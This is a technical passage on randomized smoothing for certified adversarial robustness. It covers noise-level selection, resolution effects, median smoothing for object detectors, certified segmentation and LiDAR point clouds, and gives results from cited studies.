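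The proof of Theorem 1 fails because it relies on the overlap between two Gaussians of equal width, and in high dimensions even a small difference in width nearly eliminates that overlap. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the ℓ2 norm of the noise is about 97.0 at σ = 0.25 and 98.9 at σ = 0.255. The standard deviation of the norm is only 0.18, so noise drawn at one level almost never has a norm typical of the other. The vote at one level therefore gives no useful bound on the vote at the other.

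Dual Randomized Smoothing (Sun et al., December 2025) avoids the problem because the smoothed model that selects σ also certifies that σ stays the same within the final radius. Outside that radius, σ can vary freely.

Some earlier methods kept σ constant by dividing the input space into regions during use and storing a σ for each region, so a certificate could depend on which images the system had processed before. Dual Randomized Smoothing stores nothing between images. It splits the failure probability between its two models, which reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

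Sun and colleagues compared their system with Multiscale, a 2024 method by Jeong and Shin that uses the largest noise level at which it can certify the image. These are the ImageNet results, with the fixed noise levels for reference:

| Certified accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
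| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual Randomized Smoothing beats Multiscale at radii 0.5 to 1.5 but scores eight points lower at 2.0. At every radius in the table, the better of the two fixed noise levels beats Dual Randomized Smoothing. This is despite the comparison slightly favouring the two adaptive methods, which both use fine-tuned components while the fixed systems use existing models unchanged. Dual Randomized Smoothing does offer a single model that keeps 74% accuracy on unaltered images and certifies 17% at radius 2.0.

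The drawback of adapting the noise level is clearer on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, Dual Randomized Smoothing certified 45.3% of images, compared with 57.0% for a fixed σ of 0.25. At radius 2.0, it certified 6.7%, compared with 4.9% for a fixed σ of 1.0.

A likely reason for the loss at small radii is that the selector works under heavy noise. Sun and colleagues smooth it with a σ at least as large as the largest on the list, so that its sampling ceiling does not limit the result. An image that is easiest to classify at σ = 0.25 must therefore first go through a selector at σ = 1.0. If the selector's votes are split, the final radius is small even if the classifier is consistent.

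Adding more noise levels to the list can lower certified accuracy. With existing models and no fine-tuning, a list of 0.25 and 0.5 gave 48.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Adding 1.0 lowered this to 41.3%, and also adding 0.75 lowered it to 35.0%. The two-level system nearly matched a fixed σ of 0.5 at radii 0.5 to 1.5 and was five percentage points more accurate on unaltered images, but it certified nothing at radius 1.75.

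On one RTX 4090 graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. Multiscale averaged 20.2 seconds but could take up to 42. Preparing the selector's training labels for ImageNet took 42 hours on 128 of these cards. An engineer who cares about only one radius can use the best fixed σ for that radius instead.

### Higher resolution allows more noise

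Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. At σ = 0.5, a hummingbird is easy to recognize in a 224 × 224 photograph but not in a 56 × 56 version. This tolerance helps offset a possible disadvantage for large images, since a given ℓ2 change is less visible when spread over more pixels and the radius formula does not include the number of pixels.

A smoothed model for 112 × 112 images at σ = 0.25 can be adapted to 224 × 224 images at σ = 0.5. After noise is added to the larger image, each 2 × 2 block of pixels is averaged and the result is passed to the same base model. Averaging four independent noise draws halves their standard deviation, so the base model still receives images with noise at σ = 0.25. The votes are unchanged and σ has doubled, so the certified radius doubles too.

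When each pixel becomes four, the same change in brightness has twice the ℓ2 norm, so the doubled radius does not mean that the model can withstand a more visible change across the whole picture. Engineers should therefore be careful when comparing radii across resolutions, and should increase σ in proportion to the image's side length if they want to protect each pixel against the same change.

The same calculation applies when a pipeline shrinks camera frames before adding noise. Shrinking an 896 × 896 frame to 224 × 224 by averaging 4 × 4 blocks reduces the ℓ2 norm of any change to the frame to at most a quarter of its original value. A radius of 0.5 on the small image therefore guarantees a radius of 2.0 on the original frame. If the pipeline instead keeps one pixel from each block, an attacker can put the whole change into the pixels it keeps, so the guaranteed radius stays at 0.5.

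### Why other norms are harder

High resolution is a problem for some other kinds of attack. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied the ℓp norms, which raise each coordinate's change to the power p before adding them up and taking the p-th root. For p of 2 or more, Gaussian smoothing of an input with d coordinates certifies the radius

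$$r_p = \frac{\sigma}{2\,d^{\frac12-\frac1p}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

At p = 2 the exponent of d is zero, and the radius is the one in Theorem 1. For the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each coordinate separately, the radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore allows every value to change by 2.3 grey levels on a CIFAR-10 image, but by only a third of a grey level on a 224 × 224 image.

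Changing the shape of the noise does not remove this dependence on d. Kumar and colleagues proved this for any noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, symmetric around zero and continuous. They used a base model that adds up the coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. The total noise has a standard deviation of σ√d, whatever its shape. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by t moves the total by td, so a t of a few times σ/√d is enough to change the answer.

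Their bound leaves a little room to improve on Gaussian noise. If the leading class has 99% of the votes and the runner-up has 1%, no such noise can certify more than about three times the Gaussian radius. On CIFAR-10, they found that the shape of the noise had almost no effect on the base model's accuracy at a given σ. Uniform noise is far worse in theory. At σ = 0.25 on a 224 × 224 image, it cannot guarantee even an ℓ2 radius of 0.003 from the vote shares alone.

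*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) contrasts these limits with the argument that larger images allow more noise. The limits and the argument are compatible. Doubling an image's side length doubles √d, so if σ can also double, the ℓ∞ radius, and with it the protection against small changes to every pixel, stays roughly the same. The radius shrinks only if σ grows more slowly than √d.

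For Gaussian noise, an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius is about 5σ for an image of any size, although some papers describe the radius itself as shrinking with image size. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which presents a different method under the same name, quotes the limit as 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a share p_A of the noise. With Gaussian noise, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel.

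### What an ℓ2 radius covers on a real camera

An ℓ2 certificate is useful against an attacker who can make small changes to the digital image, for example by tampering with the data between the camera and the computer. It covers very few physical changes to the scene. Stickers are far outside every certificate in the ImageNet table, since changing just three pixels from black to white already gives an ℓ2 distance of 3.0, the largest radius in the table.

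Small changes to the whole image also exceed the radius quickly. Brightening a 224 × 224 image by five grey levels has a norm of 7.6, and ordinary sensor noise with a standard deviation of two grey levels has a norm of about 3. If the sensor noise is Gaussian, however, it barely changes the smoothed model's vote, because combining it with the smoothing noise raises the effective σ only from 0.25 to 0.2501. This follows from the noise being random, not from the certificate, which covers only worst-case changes inside the radius.

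Camera movement is harder still to certify, because objects shift to different pixels. If a 100-pixel-tall vertical edge between black and white moves sideways by one pixel, 300 colour values change by the full scale and the norm of the change is 17.3. Raising σ enough to cover such a change would hide the picture. Certifying camera movement therefore requires extra information about how the image changes as the camera moves.

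### Pixel-wise smoothing for camera movement

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, obtain this information from a dense 3D model of the scene made of coloured points, which lets them calculate the image from any camera position. They consider movement along, or rotation around, one axis at a time. Their method computes the image at many closely spaced positions along the permitted movement and certifies each image with ordinary Gaussian smoothing. If neighbouring images are close enough, the certified balls around them contain every image in between.

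The spacing must be fine enough that, between two neighbouring positions, each pixel shows only the colour it has at one end or the other. Suppose the two end images are a distance D apart. An image in between matches the first at some pixels and the second at all the others, so its squared distances to the two add up to D². It must therefore lie within D/√2 of at least one of them. The movement is certified if all the positions have the same leading class and

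$$\frac{D_{\max}}{\sqrt 2} < R_{\min}$$

where D_max is the largest distance between neighbouring images and R_min is the smallest certified radius. If R_min is 0.5, neighbouring images may be up to about 0.71 apart.

Hu and colleagues tested pixel-wise smoothing on MetaRoom, a dataset of 20 indoor objects, and compared it with an earlier method that adds random noise to the camera position itself. To certify a movement of 10 millimetres along the viewing direction, the earlier method needed 10,000 computed images and pixel-wise smoothing needed about 3,500. Pixel-wise smoothing with a diffusion denoiser had a certified accuracy of 39.2%, compared with 49.1% for the earlier method. The abstract's "approximately 80% certified accuracy" is the ratio of these two figures. At 20 millimetres, certified accuracy was 30.0% for pixel-wise smoothing and 47.5% for the earlier method.

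The choice of σ again involves a compromise. These are the certified accuracies without the diffusion denoiser:

| Movement | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm along the viewing direction | 19.8% | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| 5 mm sideways | 0.0% | 19.2% | 11.7% |
| 0.7° rotation around the viewing direction | 0.0% | 13.3% | 9.2% |

At σ = 0.25, the certified radii are often too small to cover the distance between neighbouring images. At σ = 0.75, the base model makes more mistakes. Using more positions shortens the distance, up to a limit. For a rotation of 0.25° around the vertical axis at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 8.3% with 1,000 positions to 15.0% with 5,000, and then stopped rising.

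The method needs fewer computed images but may need many more runs of the network, because it requires a vote at every position. With 10,000 noisy copies at each of 3,500 positions, certifying one movement takes 35 million runs. The confidence bounds must also hold at all positions at once, so an engineer has to divide α among the positions.

The basic version needs the complete 3D model of the scene. Another version works from the points visible in a single frame, such as one from a depth camera, and needs about 5,900 computed images for the 10-millimetre movement. It assumes that points hidden in that frame do not come into view in front of the known ones. Hu and colleagues did not test either version on real camera images or outdoor driving scenes.

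The certified movements are also small for a vehicle. A car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 10 millimetres in a thousandth of a second, so the certificate is more relevant to a camera that vibrates or has shifted slightly on its mount. It assumes the scene stays still, so it does not cover another car moving or turning.

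## Certifying boxes and confidence scores

A majority vote only works if many noisy copies get exactly the same answer. A classifier can give many copies the same label, but a detector might place a car's right edge at pixel 412.3 on one copy and 411.8 on the next, so almost every position gets only one vote. The number of boxes can also differ between copies. If the whole list of boxes were treated as one class, that class would change whenever a single box moved or disappeared.

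*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing, which replaces the vote with the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies. The paper presents it as the first certified defence for object detectors. The certificate is an interval guaranteed to contain this median under any attack within a set size limit.

### The percentile bound

Let f be any function that takes an image and returns one number, such as the position of a car's right edge. Write h_p(x) for the value that a share p of its outputs on noisy copies of x fall below, so that h_0.5(x) is the median. For every change δ with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε,

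$$h_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;h_{0.5}(x+\delta)\;\le\;h_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)$$

The proof uses the Lipschitz form of the guarantee, by which a change of size ε lowers Φ⁻¹ of any vote share by at most ε/σ. If t is the upper percentile, the output is at most t on a share Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy copies. After the change, that share is at least Φ(ε/σ − ε/σ) = Φ(0) = 1/2, so the median output is still at most t. The same argument, applied to outputs at or above the lower percentile, shows that the median also stays at or above that percentile.

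Suppose ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. Then ε/σ is 0.5, Φ(−0.5) is about 0.31 and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so the median after any permitted change lies between the original 31st and 69th percentiles. If the edge positions follow a bell curve around pixel 412 with a standard deviation of 6 pixels, those percentiles are 409 and 415. Doubling ε to 0.5 widens the bounds to the 16th and 84th percentiles, or pixels 406 and 418.

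The same method bounds confidence scores, where usually only the lower bound matters. Suppose a detector gives a car a confidence of 0.95 on 80% of noisy copies and misses it on the rest, and we count each miss as a confidence of zero. The median confidence is then 0.95. At ε = 0.25 the lower bound is the 31st percentile, which is also 0.95, so the median cannot fall below a reporting threshold of 0.8. At ε = 0.5 the lower bound is the 16th percentile, which is zero, so the car could go unreported.

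### Why the median works better than the mean

Averaging the outputs also gives a certificate, but a weak one when the range of possible outputs is wide. The bound for a mean depends only on the mean and on the smallest and largest possible outputs. In an image 640 pixels wide, an average edge position of 320 gives an interval from about 197 to 443 at ε/σ = 0.5, even if every noisy copy puts the edge within a pixel of 320. The interval is narrower near the sides of the image, where an average position of 20 gives roughly 6 to 55.

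The median also resists outliers. If 5% of noisy copies put the car's edge at pixel 612 instead of near 412, the mean moves by 10 pixels and the median by less than half a pixel. If the copies are split 60–40 between two separate cars, the mean is a box between them, while the median is the more common box. But the method treats each coordinate separately, so with three or more candidate boxes, the four medians can come from different boxes.

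Researchers are still working on both problems. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) keeps the mean and develops certificates for it. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) divides the possible outputs into regions and bounds how much a change to the input can alter each region's probability.

### Estimating the percentiles from samples

Chiang and colleagues estimate the percentiles from order statistics, which are the sampled outputs sorted from smallest to largest. Let X_(k) be the k-th smallest of n outputs. It is a valid upper bound on the true percentile h_p if fewer than k outputs fall below h_p, which happens with probability

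$$\Pr[X_{(k)}\ge h_p]=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

The algorithm picks the smallest k for which this probability reaches the required confidence. (The formula in the paper sums from 1 to k instead, which can put the upper bound one place too low in the sorted list. With thousands of copies this hardly matters.)

Chiang and colleagues use 2,000 copies and a confidence of 99.999% for each bound. In the example with the 31st and 69th percentiles, the algorithm would use roughly the 530th and 1,470th sorted values, or the 26.5th and 73.5th percentiles. Sampling therefore widens the interval from 3 pixels on each side of the median to about 3.8.

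The confidence level is strict because one image requires many bounds. Each box has four coordinates and a label, each with an upper and a lower bound, so ten boxes need 100 bounds. The chance that at least one of them is wrong can reach 0.1%.

### Matching boxes across noisy copies

To take a median, the method has to match boxes across the noisy copies, because a detector returns them in no fixed order. The first box might be a car on one copy and a pedestrian on the next. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes on every copy, either by position or by objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. The first box in each sorted list goes into slot 1, the second into slot 2, and so on. If a copy has too few boxes, they fill the empty slots with infinity.

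With sorting alone, one unreliable detection can ruin the certificates of several objects. Suppose three cars have left edges at pixels 100, 300 and 500, and the detector misses the leftmost car on 10% of noisy copies. On those copies the other two cars move up one slot. Slot 1 then contains 100 on 90% of copies and 300 on 10%, slot 2 contains 300 and 500 in the same proportions, and slot 3 contains 500 and infinity. The three medians are still correct. But with σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the values used in the paper's main experiments, the upper bound is the 92.5th percentile, so the three upper bounds become 300, 500 and infinity.

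Binning limits this damage by giving each group of boxes its own list. With a separate bin for each label, a dog that the detector finds in only some copies no longer affects the car boxes. Chiang and colleagues also divide the image into a 3 × 3 grid and group boxes by the cell that contains their centre. A box whose centre is near a grid line can still switch cells between copies.

They tested these choices on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The results below are given as average precision (AP), which combines precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Certified AP is a lower limit on AP under any permitted change.

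| Bins | Sorted by | Denoiser | AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Score | Yes | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| None | Position | Yes | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| Label | Position | Yes | 29.8% | 3.3% |
| Position | Position | Yes | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| Label and position | Position | Yes | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| Label and position | Position | No | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Poor matching can reduce certified recall. Without bins, lowering the score threshold from 0.8 to 0.1 increased ordinary recall from 19.8% to 27.0% but reduced certified recall from 6.8% to 3.8%, probably because the extra low-scoring boxes appear on only some noisy copies and push other boxes into the wrong slots. With both kinds of bins, the same change increased certified recall from 11.4% to 14.7%.

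### From intervals to a certified box

Each edge of a box has a lower and an upper bound. The IoU with the true box falls as an edge moves away from its true position, so the worst case has every edge at one end of its interval. The method therefore checks only 2⁴ = 16 boxes and certifies the smallest IoU among them. It treats the label as a fifth coordinate and certifies it only if its two bounds are equal.

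The same interval lowers the worst-case IoU more for a small box. If the median box is exactly right and each edge can move by 3 pixels, a 100 × 60 pixel car has a worst-case IoU of 0.85. For a distant pedestrian's 12 × 12 pixel head, the worst case is a 6 × 6 box with an IoU of 0.25, well below the threshold.

### Certified detection results on COCO

Chiang and colleagues put an existing denoising network, DnCNN, in front of each detector without retraining the detector, following the denoised smoothing approach for classifiers. The noise level was σ = 0.25, and the certificates cover changes up to ε = 0.36.

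| Detector | AP without smoothing | AP with smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Smoothing reduces YOLOv3's AP on unaltered images by about a third, and the resulting guarantee is far too weak for a vehicle. The two detectors that outperform YOLOv3 without smoothing have less than half its certified AP, so an engineer can't choose a base detector by its ordinary accuracy. The paper's main text gives the test set as 5,000 images, but an appendix refers to the first 500, so the precision of these figures is uncertain.

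Another experiment varied ε for YOLOv3 with a score threshold of 0.8. Without any attack, precision was 89.3% and recall was 16.1%.

| ε | Percentiles used | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34th and 66th | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 16th and 84th | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 | 7.5th and 92.5th | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.3rd and 97.7th | 15.8% | 6.8% |

Certified precision falls faster because it divides the number of certified boxes by the largest number of boxes the detector could report after a permitted change. A slot that is empty on most copies but contains a false detection on a few still counts towards that maximum.

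The true robustness may be much better than these numbers. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their most robust smoothed detector, recall fell by only 1.1%, so they concluded that the bound is probably quite loose. But the attack took only 20 steps and used five noisy copies to estimate each gradient, so a stronger attack might do more damage.

Every smoothed detection also takes 2,000 runs of the detector, one for each noisy copy of the input. Using fewer copies reduces computation, but at ε = 0.36 and the same confidence level, a finite upper bound requires at least 148 copies.

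### How noise harms a detector

Noise can make a detector miss an object, lower its confidence or shift the box. Missed objects make certification especially difficult. At ε = 0.36 with 2,000 noisy copies, a box that is missing from more than about 5% of the copies cannot be certified, however accurately the detector places it on the others.

On COCO without a denoiser, the noise evidently pushed many correct boxes down to scores where false detections are common. At a score threshold of 0.8, YOLOv3 with both kinds of bins found 8.9% of objects without the denoiser and 20.9% with it. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised recall without the denoiser to 18.6% but cut precision from 64% to 22%.

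Results for fog suggest that missed objects and low scores matter more than shifted boxes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, found that fog lowered recall and confidence but did not shift the remaining boxes. In moderate to heavy fog, the ordinary detector made no confident correct detections, while a detector trained on foggy images still made many with scores near 0.8. This suggests that training detectors on noisy images, which Chiang and colleagues did not try, could improve their certificates too, although fog differs from Gaussian noise.

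When Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) pixelated COCO images in *Robust Onion*, detectors lost a larger share of their accuracy on objects of 32 × 32 pixels or less than on objects of at least 96 × 96. About 42% of the objects in COCO are in the smaller group. Accuracy also fell more in images with more than three objects. Crowded images are a further problem for median smoothing because one missed object can disturb the matching of the others.

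*OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark for surveillance cameras, reports that the accuracy of the RetinaNet detector fell to about a third at the highest level of Gaussian noise tested. Ordinary camera noise is much milder. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) found that noise from amplifying the camera signal made little difference to accuracy up to a gain of 40 decibels, but reduced it significantly at 48. A detector that works well with a normal car camera can therefore fail under the Gaussian noise used in randomized smoothing.

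### Certified detection in 2025 and 2026

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified defences for object detection as "still at an early stage". The smoothing method it surveys is still the one from 2020, which it notes is hard to use where a quick answer matters because it needs 2,000 runs per image.

Two methods from 2025 analyse the network's calculations directly instead of sampling. VerifIoU bounds the worst-case IoU for single-object detectors. Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified a modified YOLOv2 detector that finds runways in 128 × 128 pixel crops. They used interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each layer can produce when the input varies within given limits. Their certificates cover ℓ∞ changes, so they are not directly comparable with the COCO results. According to Lébé and colleagues, neither approach yet works for large detectors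 and datasets.

Lébé and colleagues limit how strongly most layers of a detector can amplify a change in their input. On the KITTI driving dataset, this lowered the FCOS detector's class-averaged AP on clean images from 78.7% to 74.7%. Under an attack on object classification with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0, it raised AP from 35.1% to 69.0%. The method needs only one run per image, but the robustness gain is an empirical result. The design gives no certificate for the boxes because the layers that produce their final coordinates have no such limit.

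Defences against stickers and other patches are a separate line of work. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared nine empirical defences with two certified ones. The best empirical defences outperformed the certified ones, keeping AP above 80% with one to three patches. The certified defences also need strict assumptions, such as a limit on the number and size of patches. Huang and colleagues extended median smoothing to confidence scores and 3D boxes for detectors that use both camera and LiDAR.

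### Labelling every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. Majority voting works here because each pixel has a class, but a 1024 × 2048 image needs about two million votes. If each certificate has a failure probability of 0.001, about 2,000 could be wrong. Requiring every pixel to be certified would also mean that one unstable pixel could prevent the whole image from being certified.

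Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, solved both problems with the algorithm SegCertify. It labels a pixel only if it can show that the top-class probability is above a fixed threshold τ, and abstains otherwise. Every labelled pixel has the same certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). With τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.17.

The simplest way to keep the chance of any error in the whole image below α is to divide α by the number of pixels, N. With 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.75, a single pixel tested at α = 0.001 needs 89 matching votes, and a pixel in a two-million-pixel image needs 98 after this correction. SegCertify uses the slightly less strict Holm correction, which sorts the pixels by the strength of their evidence, tests the strongest at α/N, the next at α/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure.

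Fischer and colleagues trained a segmentation network with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 and tested it on 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. In some tests they shrank each noisy image before running the network and enlarged the result afterwards.

| Image size for the network | σ | Certified radius | Pixels certified and correct | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% |
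| Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% |
| Quarter | 0.50 | 0.34 | 82% | 13% |

Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, which explains the large gain at σ = 0.50. A network trained without noise labelled 97% of pixels correctly at full size. The loss is larger by mean IoU, which compares predicted and true regions for each class and counts every class equally. It fell from 0.81 to 0.59 at σ = 0.25. The abstentions cluster where classes meet, such as the outline of a pedestrian against the road. Each full-size image took about 93 seconds, compared with half a second for one run of the network.

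On Pascal Context, a more varied set of photographs with 59 classes, SegCertify certified 55% of pixels correctly at radius 0.17 and abstained on 22%. The ordinary network labelled 77% of pixels correctly.

The algorithm also works on point clouds. Fischer and colleagues used it to label the parts of ShapeNet objects, each with 2,048 points and scaled to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.17, it certified 62% of points correctly and abstained on 32%. When the network also received the surface direction at each point, it certified 78% correctly and abstained on 16%. However, the noise applied only to the positions, so the certificate does not cover changes to the surface directions. Point clouds were harder to certify than images partly because noise can move a point onto a different part of the object, where another label would be correct.

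## Choosing the noise level for point clouds

The noise level σ is in units of brightness for images but length for LiDAR scans, so engineers can compare LiDAR noise directly with the sizes of objects in the street. At σ = 0.25 metres per coordinate, a point moves by 0.4 metres on average, while a typical car is about 1.8 metres wide and a pedestrian about half a metre. Automotive LiDAR sensors usually measure distance to within a few centimetres, so this noise is roughly ten times the sensor's error.

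### What noise does to a street scan

Noise makes surfaces thicker. The side of a car is nearly flat in a clean scan, but at σ = 0.25 metres, 95% of its points lie in a layer about one metre thick. At σ = 0.5 metres, the layer is two metres thick, which is more than the width of the car. Noise also makes objects wider, especially small ones. Measured by the standard deviation of the point positions, the rear of a car becomes 11% wider at σ = 0.25 metres, while a pedestrian becomes twice as wide.

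The noise creates clutter above the road. About 2.3% of road points rise by more than 2σ, or half a metre. In a scan with 50,000 road points, this puts more than 1,100 at bumper height or above, where the detector has to tell them apart from real obstacles.

Many LiDAR detectors divide space into boxes called voxels, often 5 to 20 centimetres wide, and compute features from the points in each one. The table gives the chance that a point stays in its voxel after noise is added, assuming that voxels are cubic and the point starts at a random position inside one.

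| σ | Average movement of a point | Stays in a 10 cm voxel | Stays in a 20 cm voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m | 3 cm | 59% | 78% |
| 0.05 m | 8 cm | 23% | 51% |
| 0.10 m | 16 cm | 5% | 23% |
| 0.25 m | 40 cm | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.50 m | 80 cm | 0.05% | 0.4% |

At σ = 0.25, noise moves almost every point into a different voxel, so a detector trained on clean scans receives a pattern of filled and empty voxels unlike any in its training data. Suppose the rear of a nearby car returns 500 points. In a clean scan, they occupy about 270 voxels of 10 centimetres, or nearly two points per voxel. Noise scatters them through a region of about 2,700 voxels, and most occupied voxels then contain a single point. Larger voxels tolerate more noise but discard detail that helps detect small objects.

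A LiDAR sensor sends out its beams at fixed angles, so the number of returns from an object falls with the square of its distance. A car with 500 points at 20 metres has about 31 at 80 metres. Its position is still fairly easy to recover, because averaging cancels much of the noise. At σ = 0.25, the error in the average position is about 1 centimetre per coordinate with 500 points and 4.5 centimetres with 31. The shape is harder to recover, because 31 points spread through several cubic metres no longer trace a roof line or a corner, and a few stray road points can change the apparent outline. The detector may then miss the car in too many noisy copies for median smoothing to certify it.

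### Noise as a share of an object's size

Object datasets usually scale each shape to fit a sphere of radius 1, while a street scan is measured in metres. Dividing the scan's σ by the radius of a sphere that would enclose the real object converts it to the dataset's scale. A car 4.5 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high fits in a sphere with a radius of about 2.5 metres, so noise of σ = 0.25 metres corresponds to σ = 0.1 in the dataset. For a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall, the radius is about 0.9 metres, and the same noise corresponds to σ = 0.28.

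A single noise level in metres is therefore nearly three times as large relative to a pedestrian as it is relative to a car. Adding less noise to points that seem to belong to pedestrians would not solve this safely, because the noise level would then depend on the input.

### Smoothed classifiers on ModelNet40

ModelNet40 is a collection of 12,311 computer-aided design models in 40 classes, such as chairs and aeroplanes. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) smoothed two classifiers, PointNet and DGCNN, on it with σ = 0.2. PointNet processes each point separately and then keeps the largest value of each feature over all points. DGCNN also compares points with their neighbours. Both were more than 80% accurate on unaltered shapes, but DGCNN had significantly higher certified accuracy.

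These results may not carry over to LiDAR, even though σ = 0.2 would amount to about half a metre on a car. Points in ModelNet40 come from all sides of a complete model, while a LiDAR sensor receives returns only from the sides that face it. The dataset also has no road, neighbouring objects or distant shapes with only a handful of points. The next section covers Huang and colleagues' results for SECOND, a detector that works on street scans, along with those for fusion detectors.

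### Training noise and smoothing noise on ShapeNet

Fischer and colleagues varied both noise levels when they used SegCertify to label the parts of ShapeNet objects. They trained one network at σ = 0.25 and another at σ = 0.5. A higher threshold τ gives a larger radius and more abstentions. These are the results for networks that received only the point positions:

| Training σ | Smoothing σ | Threshold τ | Certified radius | Correct and certified | Abstentions |
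|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 62% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 52% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 41% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 20% | 78% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 57% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 47% | 44% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 41% | 54% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 30% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 11% | 87% |

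As with images, the best noise level depends on the radius. Lighter noise is better at a radius of 0.17. Heavier noise catches up at around 0.4, since it certifies 41% of points at 0.52, while lighter noise drops to 41% by 0.41. At 0.58 heavier noise is clearly ahead, because it still certifies 30% at 0.82.

The fifth row of the table shows a network trained with noise too heavy for the smoothing noise. It abstained less often than the matched network (23% compared with 32%) but mislabeled 20% of points instead of 6%. This agrees with the earlier suggestion that such a network relies on coarse shapes. When the networks also received the surface direction at each point, the matched network mislabeled 6% of points and the one trained with too much noise mislabeled 16%.

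Training with noise greatly reduces accuracy on this task. An ordinary network labelled 90% of points correctly, while networks trained at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 labelled 81% and 70% correctly when run without smoothing. Certification took 54 seconds per object with 1,000 noisy copies and about 497 seconds with the 10,000 copies that Fischer and colleagues used for thresholds of 0.95 and above.

### What a radius in metres covers

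The certified radius is a single allowance that all the points share. If k points each move by the same distance, the ℓ2 norm of the change is √k times that distance. A radius of 0.5 metres therefore covers any of these changes:

- one point that moves just under 50 centimetres;
- 25 points that move just under 10 centimetres each;
- 100 points that move just under 5 centimetres each;
- 10,000 points that move just under 5 millimetres each.

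How far a whole object can shift depends on how many points it has. The car with 500 points can shift by about 2.2 centimetres, and the same car with 31 points by about 9 centimetres. The same radius therefore allows a larger shift for a distant object, which has fewer points, but the detector's outputs for that object are also less consistent under noise.

Ordinary range error is too large for the certificate to cover. If 100,000 returns each have an error of about 2 centimetres, the combined error has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.3 metres. As with sensor noise in images, this rarely matters in practice, because the error in each return is random and small compared with σ.

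A file stores points as an ordered list, and the ℓ2 norm compares each point with the one at the same position in the altered list. An attacker who only shuffled the list could therefore produce a huge norm without changing the scene. PointNet and DGCNN ignore the order of their input, and Schuchardt and colleagues proved that Gaussian smoothing preserves this property. For such models, we can match the old and new points in whichever way gives the smallest total change and compare that change with the certified radius.

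Gaussian smoothing does not cover added or deleted points, even for these models. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) explains that the method requires the altered input to have the same size as the original. A noisy copy of a 1,000-point scan is a list of 3,000 numbers, while a noisy copy of a 1,001-point scan is a list of 3,003, so the distributions of noisy copies for the two scans do not overlap.

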